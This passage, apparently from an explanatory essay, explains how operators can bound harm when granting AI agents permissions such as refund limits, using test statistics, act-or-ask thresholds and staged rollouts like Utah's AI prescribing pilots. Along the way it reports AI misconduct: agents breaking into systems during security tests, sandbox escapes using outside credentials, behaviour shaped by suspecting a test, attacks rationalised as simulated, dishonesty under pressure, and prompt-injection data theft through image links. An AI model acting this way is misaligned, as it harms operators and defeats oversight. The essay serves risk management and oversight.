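The rule of three is based on the number of independent runs. Suppose the shop writes 15 scenarios and runs each of them 200 times without a failure. For those scenarios, the average failure rate is at most about 0.1%. But customers will bring new situations. If the agent always fails in some situations and never in others, the shop has effectively made only 15 observations, and the agent could cause harm in up to 20% of new situations.

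ROGUE-AI's results are close to this extreme. Wang and colleagues reran 15 replications 30 times each with GPT-5.6-luna. All the replications that had caused harm in the main runs caused it again, and the rest stayed harmless.

A standard correction for repeated tasks divides the number of runs by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of runs per scenario and ρ is the correlation between runs of the same scenario. The table shows the corrected number for the shop's 3,000 runs. The correction is only a rough guide when there are no failures.

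| Correlation within a scenario | Effective number of runs | Bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 0.1 | 144 | 2.1% |
| 0.75 | 20 | 15% |
| 1 | 15 | 20% |

In ROGUE-AI, 75% of the variance in harm rates lay between replications. This suggests that the lower rows are the realistic ones, although that share isn't quite the same quantity as ρ. The shop would learn much more from running 3,000 different scenarios once each.

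Agents that share a model are not independent either. If 100 agents built on one model work for 30 days without a failure, the operator has 3,000 clean agent-days. But a fault that affects all of them on the same day, such as a supplier changing its date format, has had only 30 chances to appear, so the bound for that fault is 10% per day.

Some triggers are absent from nearly every run. Claude's four break-ins during security tests all depended on the same accidental internet connection. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that a scan of about 481 million transcripts found no other case as severe, which gives a rate of one in 120 million. But Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet, and it found three of the four break-ins, a rate of one in 47,000.

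The rate was higher still in the UK AI Security Institute's test, where the internet connection was deliberate. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs. These rates cover different models and kinds of misconduct, so they are not strictly comparable. Still, an operator who wants to bound the damage from a hazard should count only the runs in which the agent could have encountered it.

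Anthropic's first search also overlooked the transcripts that contained the fourth incident. The strength of a clean result depends on how reliably the checker finds failures. If it notices only half of them, 3,000 apparently clean runs support an upper bound of 0.2% on the failure rate, rather than 0.1%.

### When the agent suspects a test

AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of runs in one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. This doesn't mean that it believed it was or acted on the possibility. In the extreme case, though, an agent might fail only in the 4% of runs where it didn't consider this. Only 120 of 3,000 clean runs would then provide evidence about how often it fails, and its failure rate in such runs could be as high as 2.5%. If the agent never suspected a test in real use, the expected harm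 with $1 million at stake could still be as high as $25,000 per run.

Some evidence suggests that models' suspicion of being tested affects what they do. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), cheema discusses an audit in which Anthropic examined its models' internal states. In 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts, awareness of a test appeared to shape a concrete choice, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. But cheema points out that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much the awareness changed behaviour, or in which direction.

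An agent that suspects it is being tested doesn't always behave better. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the UK test in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were part of the simulation. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. A test could therefore overstate the harm if the agent treats it as a game, or understate the harm if the agent behaves better than usual.

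An agent in a small simulated shop might find a $50 limit ordinary but suspect a test when given a $50,000 limit. If it then behaved more carefully at the higher limit, the test would show a flat region that doesn't exist in real use. If suspicion changed harm by the same proportion at every limit, the curve would still bend in the same place.

Simulations also leave out details of the real product, so a clean result can be weak evidence about that product. Eleven of the ROGUE-AI replications that the five main models did not reproduce lacked a detail of the original product. In some products, for example, the chat window automatically loads an image in the agent's reply, and the image's address carries stolen data to the attacker. After the researchers restored such details, eight of the eleven caused harm in at least one model.

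### A new model has a new curve

Anthropic tests its models in a deliberately weakened sandbox and records how often they use credentials or files from outside it. Help Net Security reported in November 2026 that Mythos 5 did so in 39% of scenarios and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026) also describes the newer model as less prone to escape.

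If every such use did the same damage, replacing the old model with the new one would cut expected harm by a factor of almost 13. If expected harm also grew with the square of the limit, an operator who tolerates a fixed amount of expected harm could then set the limit about 3.5 times as high. Going back to the older model would shrink the acceptable range by the same factor, even with the permissions unchanged.

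The improvement may be smaller in real use than in the sandbox. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the UK institute disagree about why newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 after the UK incident. The two possible explanations are better training and greater awareness of being tested. Only better training would reliably carry over to real work.

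A newer model can also be worse in some respects. Anthropic found Mythos 5.1 less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models, because it more often followed instructions to say things it knew to be false. That could matter more than a lower rate of sandbox escapes for an agent that reports its own refunds.

A harm curve can also depend on the safeguards around the model. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two products share the same underlying model, but Fable has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. A harm curve measured on Fable therefore might not apply to Mythos. Safeguards can also leave gaps in test data. When Wang and colleagues audited Claude Sonnet 5.5, a safety filter returned empty replies in the incident condition of 30 replications. They excluded these replications from the harm rate because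 an agent that never replied has not shown that it would behave safely.

Testing therefore shows that a region is flat only for the model and environment tested. When an operator replaces the model, the old results can inform the prior for the new one, but the operator can't combine clean runs from both models and apply the rule of three to the total.

### Limits that need no failure rate

Despite these problems, an operator can grant some permissions with a known limit on harm. If a cumulative cap makes it impossible for an agent to lose more than $50 a day, expected harm is at most $50 a day even if the agent fails every day. An operator who can tolerate that loss doesn't need to estimate the failure rate, and it doesn't matter whether the agent suspects a test or which model it runs on.

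The operator still has to check that the cap works, but that is easier than testing the language model. A cap is ordinary software with a short list of rules, so engineers can inspect its code and try every route around it. They can't test everything a customer might say to the model. A dollar cap also doesn't limit harms such as leaked addresses. The operator can set a hard bound on those by keeping the data out of the agent's reach.

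Real use also produces evidence much faster than most tests. An agent with 1,000 conversations a day completes 3,000 in three days and 300,000 in ten months. Anthropic reported that one kind of unwanted behaviour by Mythos 5.1 occurred in fewer than 0.01% of the responses it monitored. A test would need about 30,000 independent runs without a failure to bound a rate at that level.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* argues that testing before release is still necessary, but that control should depend mainly on staged deployment and data from the running system. These data come from real customers and software, which removes much of the gap between test and deployment. But the runs are still dependent on one another, because three busy days may all pass without a holiday rush or a failed data feed.

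Live data also reflect only the limit in force when the operator collected them. Ten months without a serious loss at a $50 limit don't show what the agent would do at $300. The payment log may help if it records refused requests as well as completed ones. If the agent repeatedly tried to issue undeserved refunds of $280, the log would show a failure that the $50 limit made harmless. The absence of such requests is weaker evidence, because an agent that knows its limit may never make them.

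## How should a permission level be chosen and later changed?

Extra permission starts to do noticeably more harm at the end of a flat region. To choose a limit, an operator also needs to know how the benefit changes as the limit rises, because the harm curve alone doesn't show whether the extra permission is worth having.

### What a higher refund limit is worth

Suppose staff must handle any refund above the agent's limit, and each one takes $4 of their time. On an average day, the shop's customers claim 12 refunds of up to $50, six of $50 to $100, two of $100 to $150 and one of $150 to $200. They also claim one of $200 to $250 every two days and one of $250 to $300 every four days. Letting the agent pay refunds of up to $50 therefore saves $48 a day. Each further $50 increase in the limit saves less than the one before, because larger refunds are rarer.

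The table compares these savings with the extra harm in the shop's test, where the delivery feed was out of date every day. The last two columns scale down the feed's share of the loss for feeds that fail less often.

| Increase in the limit | Added benefit per day | Added harm, feed fails daily | Added harm, one day in four | Added harm, one day in fifty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $50 to $100 | $24 | $0.70 | $0.18 | $0.01 |
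| $100 to $150 | $8 | $1.50 | $0.38 | $0.03 |
| $150 to $200 | $4 | $11.20 | $2.80 | $0.22 |
| $200 to $250 | $2 | $12.90 | $3.23 | $0.26 |
| $250 to $300 | $1 | $11.20 | $2.80 | $0.22 |

If benefit and expected harm both vary smoothly with the limit, the best limit is where the slopes of their curves are equal. The best limit is $150 if the feed fails daily, $200 if it fails one day in four and $300 if it fails one day in fifty, although the harm curve bends at about $147 in all three cases.

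The best limit can also lie inside the flat region. If the shop sold nothing for more than $100, a $150 limit would save no time and would still expose the shop to any failure its test had missed.

On a step curve, the shop has to compare totals, not just the next increase. Suppose harm jumps by $5 a day just above $150 and then stays level. Going to $200 adds $4 of benefit and $5 of harm, so it looks like a mistake. Going to $300 adds $7 of benefit for the same $5 of harm.

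Averages are a poor guide to losses the shop couldn't survive. A $300 limit has a low average loss when the feed rarely fails, but an attacker could still empty the $20,000 account. If the shop could survive losing $2,000 in a day, it should first set a daily cap of $2,000 and then choose the refund limit that gives the largest B(x) − H(x) under that cap. Ordinary refunds come to about $1,400 a day, so the cap would block legitimate refunds only on busy days.

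### When should the agent act, and when should it ask?

A refund limit treats all $140 refunds alike, although the agent may have good evidence for one and almost none for another. Let p be the chance that the agent is right, c the cost of asking a person and w the cost of a wrong action. Acting costs (1 − p) × w on average and asking costs c, so acting is cheaper when

p > 1 − c/w.

*Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) proves that this threshold gives the lowest expected cost if the agent judges its own accuracy correctly. If asking costs $4, the agent should pay a $40 refund when it is more than 90% sure. For a $4,000 payment to a supplier, it should be more than 99.9% sure. If staff can recover 95% of bad payments, a mistaken $4,000 payment costs $200 on average and the threshold falls to 98%.

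*Toward a Science of Intent* (Armesto and Kolb, 2026) also argues that an agent should need more confidence for more serious actions. In its example, an agent may rebook a domestic flight without asking if the fare rises by no more than $200. The paper sets this limit without deriving it, and a company could use the formula to check whether asking at that point is worth the trouble.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju had eight models predict recorded human decisions, such as whether a lender approved a loan or whether readers found a comment toxic, and then choose whether to act on the prediction or ask a person. Each prompt included a simple rule and how often it was right, for example that lenders approved 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700. The researchers estimated the accuracy at which each model would ask half the time. The last column shows how much a mistake would have to cost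 to justify that threshold if asking costs $4.

| Model | Threshold | Cost of a mistake that would justify it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% | $8.50 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | $9 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% | $21 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% | $27 |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% | $44 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | $50 |
| Llama 3.3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B | Above 100% | None |

A threshold above 100% means that, on the fitted line, the model would usually ask even when it was certain to be right. Nobody had told the models how bad a mistake would be, so no threshold in the table is wrong in itself. But an operator who replaced GPT-5-nano with GPT-5-mini and left every permission unchanged would get an agent that acts on much weaker evidence.

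The models also misjudged their own accuracy and were overconfident in 201 of 304 combinations of model and situation. When the researchers stated that a mistake was four times as bad as asking, Qwen3.5-9B's rate of correct choices between acting and asking rose from 62.0% to 63.9%. With extended reasoning as well, Qwen3.5-9B reached 78.8% and GPT-5-mini reached 87.1%.

Training Qwen3.5-9B to work through the calculation raised its score to nearly 100% when the prompt stated the accuracy. Without that figure, which most real tasks don't provide, the model made one up, usually too high, and at the fourfold cost it chose correctly only 48% to 68% of the time. The models are well behind today's best, so the thresholds may be out of date, but an operator can measure a new model in the same way.

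The formula assumes that the person who answers is always right. If reviewers catch only a share q of the agent's mistakes and never reject a good action, the threshold becomes 1 − c/(q × w). The paid testers in Anthropic's experiment caught 13.6%, and with reviewers like them, the threshold for a $40 refund drops from 90% to 26%. Asking such reviewers protects the shop so little that it should rely on a cap instead.

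The same problem can arise when an agent passes decisions to another model. Wu and Lim (2026), in *REFLEX with Jev for Efficient Selective Control in LLM Agents*, had a small decision model act when its confidence was high enough and otherwise pass the step to a stronger language model. When they raised the required confidence from 0.5 to 0.95, calls to the stronger model doubled, but the share of tasks completed fell from 95% to 88%, the same share the stronger model completed on its own. With only 100 tasks, some of the fall could be chance, but requiring more confidence didn't help.

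Two agents that are right equally often can differ in safety. In another of Wu and Lim's tests, the most tempting wrong option was to look something up in one version and to make an irreversible change in the other. The decision model was right about 84% of the time in both versions, but it wrongly made an irreversible change in 1.7% of decisions in the first and 10% in the second. An operator can therefore reduce harm by removing an irreversible option, even if the agent makes just as many mistakes.

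### How far below the threshold?

A measured threshold has an error range, so the limit should be set below the estimate. The right safety margin depends on what happens if the limit turns out to be too high. Suppose the shop estimates its threshold at $150 with a standard error of $10, and each extra dollar of limit is worth 8 cents a day.

If the curve bends gradually, as the shop's measured curve seems to, each dollar of limit adds about 2 cents of harm below the threshold and 24 cents above it. Setting the limit a dollar too high costs a net 16 cents a day, and setting it a dollar too low forgoes 6 cents. Raising the limit is worthwhile while

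0.02 + 0.22 × P(the limit is past the threshold) < 0.08,

which means while that probability is below 27%. If the error follows a normal distribution, the best limit is about $144, a margin of $6.

Suppose the loss jumps by $155 a day at the threshold. The shop should stop where the chance that the next dollar crosses the threshold reaches 0.08/155, or about one in 1,900. This happens at about $120, leaving a margin of $30. If the standard error were $20 instead of $10, the margin would be $12 for the gradual bend and $54 for the jump, so better measurement is worth more when the shop suspects a jump.

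Access is either granted or not, so an operator has to build the safety margin into another setting. For example, if the back-office agent needs both customer records and email, the shop could give it 1,000 records at a time instead of 30,000, or hold its emails for an hour before sending them.

### Widening in stages: Utah's acne pilot

Tests in a copy of the system can miss what happens with real customers, so operators often widen permissions in stages. In October 2026, Nolla Health began a one-year pilot in Utah in which an AI system diagnoses mild to moderate acne and prescribes treatment. According to the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, it may prescribe only low-risk topical treatments. Automatic rules, called hard stops, block or refer patients who are under 18, are pregnant or have severe acne. These restrictions stay in place while doctors check the system's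 work less and less. The table combines the state's account with ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026).

| Patients | Review |
|---|---|
| First 100 | Two doctors approve every prescription before it goes out |
| Up to 500 | A doctor reviews every case afterwards, at least once a week |
| Later patients | A doctor reviews at least 10% of prescriptions each month, plus all cases with a reported side effect |

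To move to the next stage, the system must agree with the doctors at least 95% of the time, miss no hard stops and cause no serious adverse events. The state must also approve the move in writing. The first stage lasts at least four weeks and the second at least eight. After a severe adverse event, the pilot immediately returns to having doctors review everything. An operator could likewise require evidence and a signature before widening a permission, but narrow it after a single alarm.

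The counts are large enough to catch common errors but too small to rule out rare harm. A system with a true agreement rate of 90% would have only about a 6% chance of reaching 95% on 100 independent cases. By the rule of three, the rate of serious reactions could still be up to 3% after 100 patients without one, and up to 0.6% after 500.

The doctors' agreement may also overstate the system's accuracy, because they are approving a recommendation already in front of them and may share the system's mistakes. A side effect that takes three months to appear could not show up in a four-week stage.

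The monthly sample is even weaker. Suppose the system issues 1,000 prescriptions a month and 1% are wrong. A sample of 100 would miss all 10 wrong ones about 35% of the time. That miss rate may be acceptable for a mild skin cream, especially as patients can message a doctor at any time, but the same sample would be a poor check on an agent that makes irreversible payments.

KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* quotes Nolla's chief medical adviser, who says the company tested more than 10,000 cases beforehand and hopes to extend the service to patients as young as 13. Even a large number of results from adults would be weak evidence for that extension.

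The counts seem to involve a lot of judgement. In an earlier Utah pilot, an AI from the company Doctronic renews existing prescriptions. Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* reports that doctors were to check the first 250 patients in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards. The state considers starting a new treatment riskier than renewing one, yet the acne pilot has smaller counts. But the acne system can prescribe far fewer drugs, and two doctors check each prescription at the start.

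Utah later changed the 250 renewals from a total for the whole pilot to a separate count for each group of drugs. This was a clear improvement, because 250 safe renewals of one kind of drug are weak evidence that renewing another kind is safe.

In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to suspend the renewal pilot despite its staged design. According to the Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), the state refused because a doctor was still approving every renewal. This approval is a good reason to think patients were safe at that stage, but it doesn't show whether the AI would be safe later with less review. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the AI generally agreed with doctors in the first five months, although the sample was small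 and Doctronic's own doctors supplied the data. The state has begun an independent review.

A company that gains from a wider permission may also give too little weight to harm to its customers. The Utah Office of AI Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) addresses this by forbidding Nolla to use its terms of service to disclaim liability for harm its AI causes.

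For the refund shop, staging is quick only for permissions that the agent uses often. If the shop requires 300 refunds without a failure at each new level, which would bound the failure rate at 1%, the range from $100 to $150 would take 150 days because it gets two refunds a day. The range from $250 to $300 would take more than three years. That increase is worth only $1 a day, so the shop could reasonably leave those refunds to its staff.

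### What official guidance recommends

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) covers most of the parameters of a permission level in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). The framework bases an agent's risk on its access to sensitive data and outside systems, whether it can change data or only read it, whether its actions are reversible, and how much it decides for itself. IMDA warns that agents can act too fast for people to stop them, and that constant approval requests cause alert fatigue. It gives the example of requiring approval for payments above "a predefined amount", but doesn't give a figure.

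Dayos, which automates office software, sorted permissions using a method included in the framework. It scored each type of IT request by how severe a mistake would be, whether someone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. The agent handles 60% of requests alone, with an audit every two weeks. For another 30%, it proposes a fix and an engineer approves it. The agent doesn't touch the remaining 10%, such as security changes.

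This is a practical way to start, but the scores are judgements. Dayos puts password resets and access requests among the low-severity, fully reversible tasks. If an attacker persuaded the agent to reset an executive's password and then read the executive's email, the company could change the password again but could not undo the leak. Testing the agent with planted attacks might show that these requests belong in a stricter group.

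Security agencies are more cautious. On May 1, 2026, CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, announced guidance on agents, issued jointly with the US National Security Agency and agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK. The summary *Five Eyes Agencies Issue Joint Guidance on Careful Adoption of Agentic AI* (2026) reports that organisations should never give agents broad or unrestricted access to sensitive data or critical systems, and should use them only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Following that advice keeps an operator near the low end of the harm curve, but a shop can't determine from it alone whether a $150 refund counts as low-risk.

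Utah's pilot has the most definite numbers of the three. They specify how much evidence the state wants before it reduces review, but they don't measure how harm changes with the permission. The Utah Office of AI Policy states a sensible principle for what to exclude: the worse a wrong answer would be, and the harder to undo, the less willing it is to allow a test.

### Objections

Some operators object that tight limits make agents useless, and inside a flat region they are often right. A $50 limit costs the shop $32 a day more in staff time than a $150 limit and prevents only $2.20 more harm, even if the feed fails every day. Requiring confirmation can also reduce what an agent gets done. One of the models in the ROGUE-AI tests completed far fewer tasks with it. A harm curve shows which limits the operator can loosen without adding much harm. The shop gets 92% of the available benefit at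 $150, so the objection is much weaker above that point.

Another objection is that people switch off limits that annoy them. Suppose staff turn off the $50 limit on 30% of days, so the agent can refund up to $300 on those days. With the feed out of date, the average loss is then 0.7 × $6.10 + 0.3 × $43.60, or about $17 a day, compared with $8.30 for a $150 limit that everyone leaves on. The $150 limit is safer if staff would disable the $50 limit on more than about 6% of days. The shop can also prevent staff from turning off the limit, but then it should expect workarounds, such as paying refunds from another account. Staff would have less reason to look for workarounds if the agent didn't request approval when it is well above the act-or-ask threshold.

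A measured threshold invites false confidence, and this is the hardest objection to answer. A figure like $147 looks exact, and people may keep using it after the model, the customers or the payment system has changed. Citigroup, for example, left a loosened trading control in place for two years without review. An expiry date would help. Utah's pilots end after 12 months unless the state grants an extension, and it can grant at most two. The shop could likewise record which model and hazards it tested. If either changes, it could return to the $50 limit until it has repeated the test. These steps don't protect the shop from a hazard nobody thought to test, so it still needs the daily cap to guard against losses it couldn't survive.
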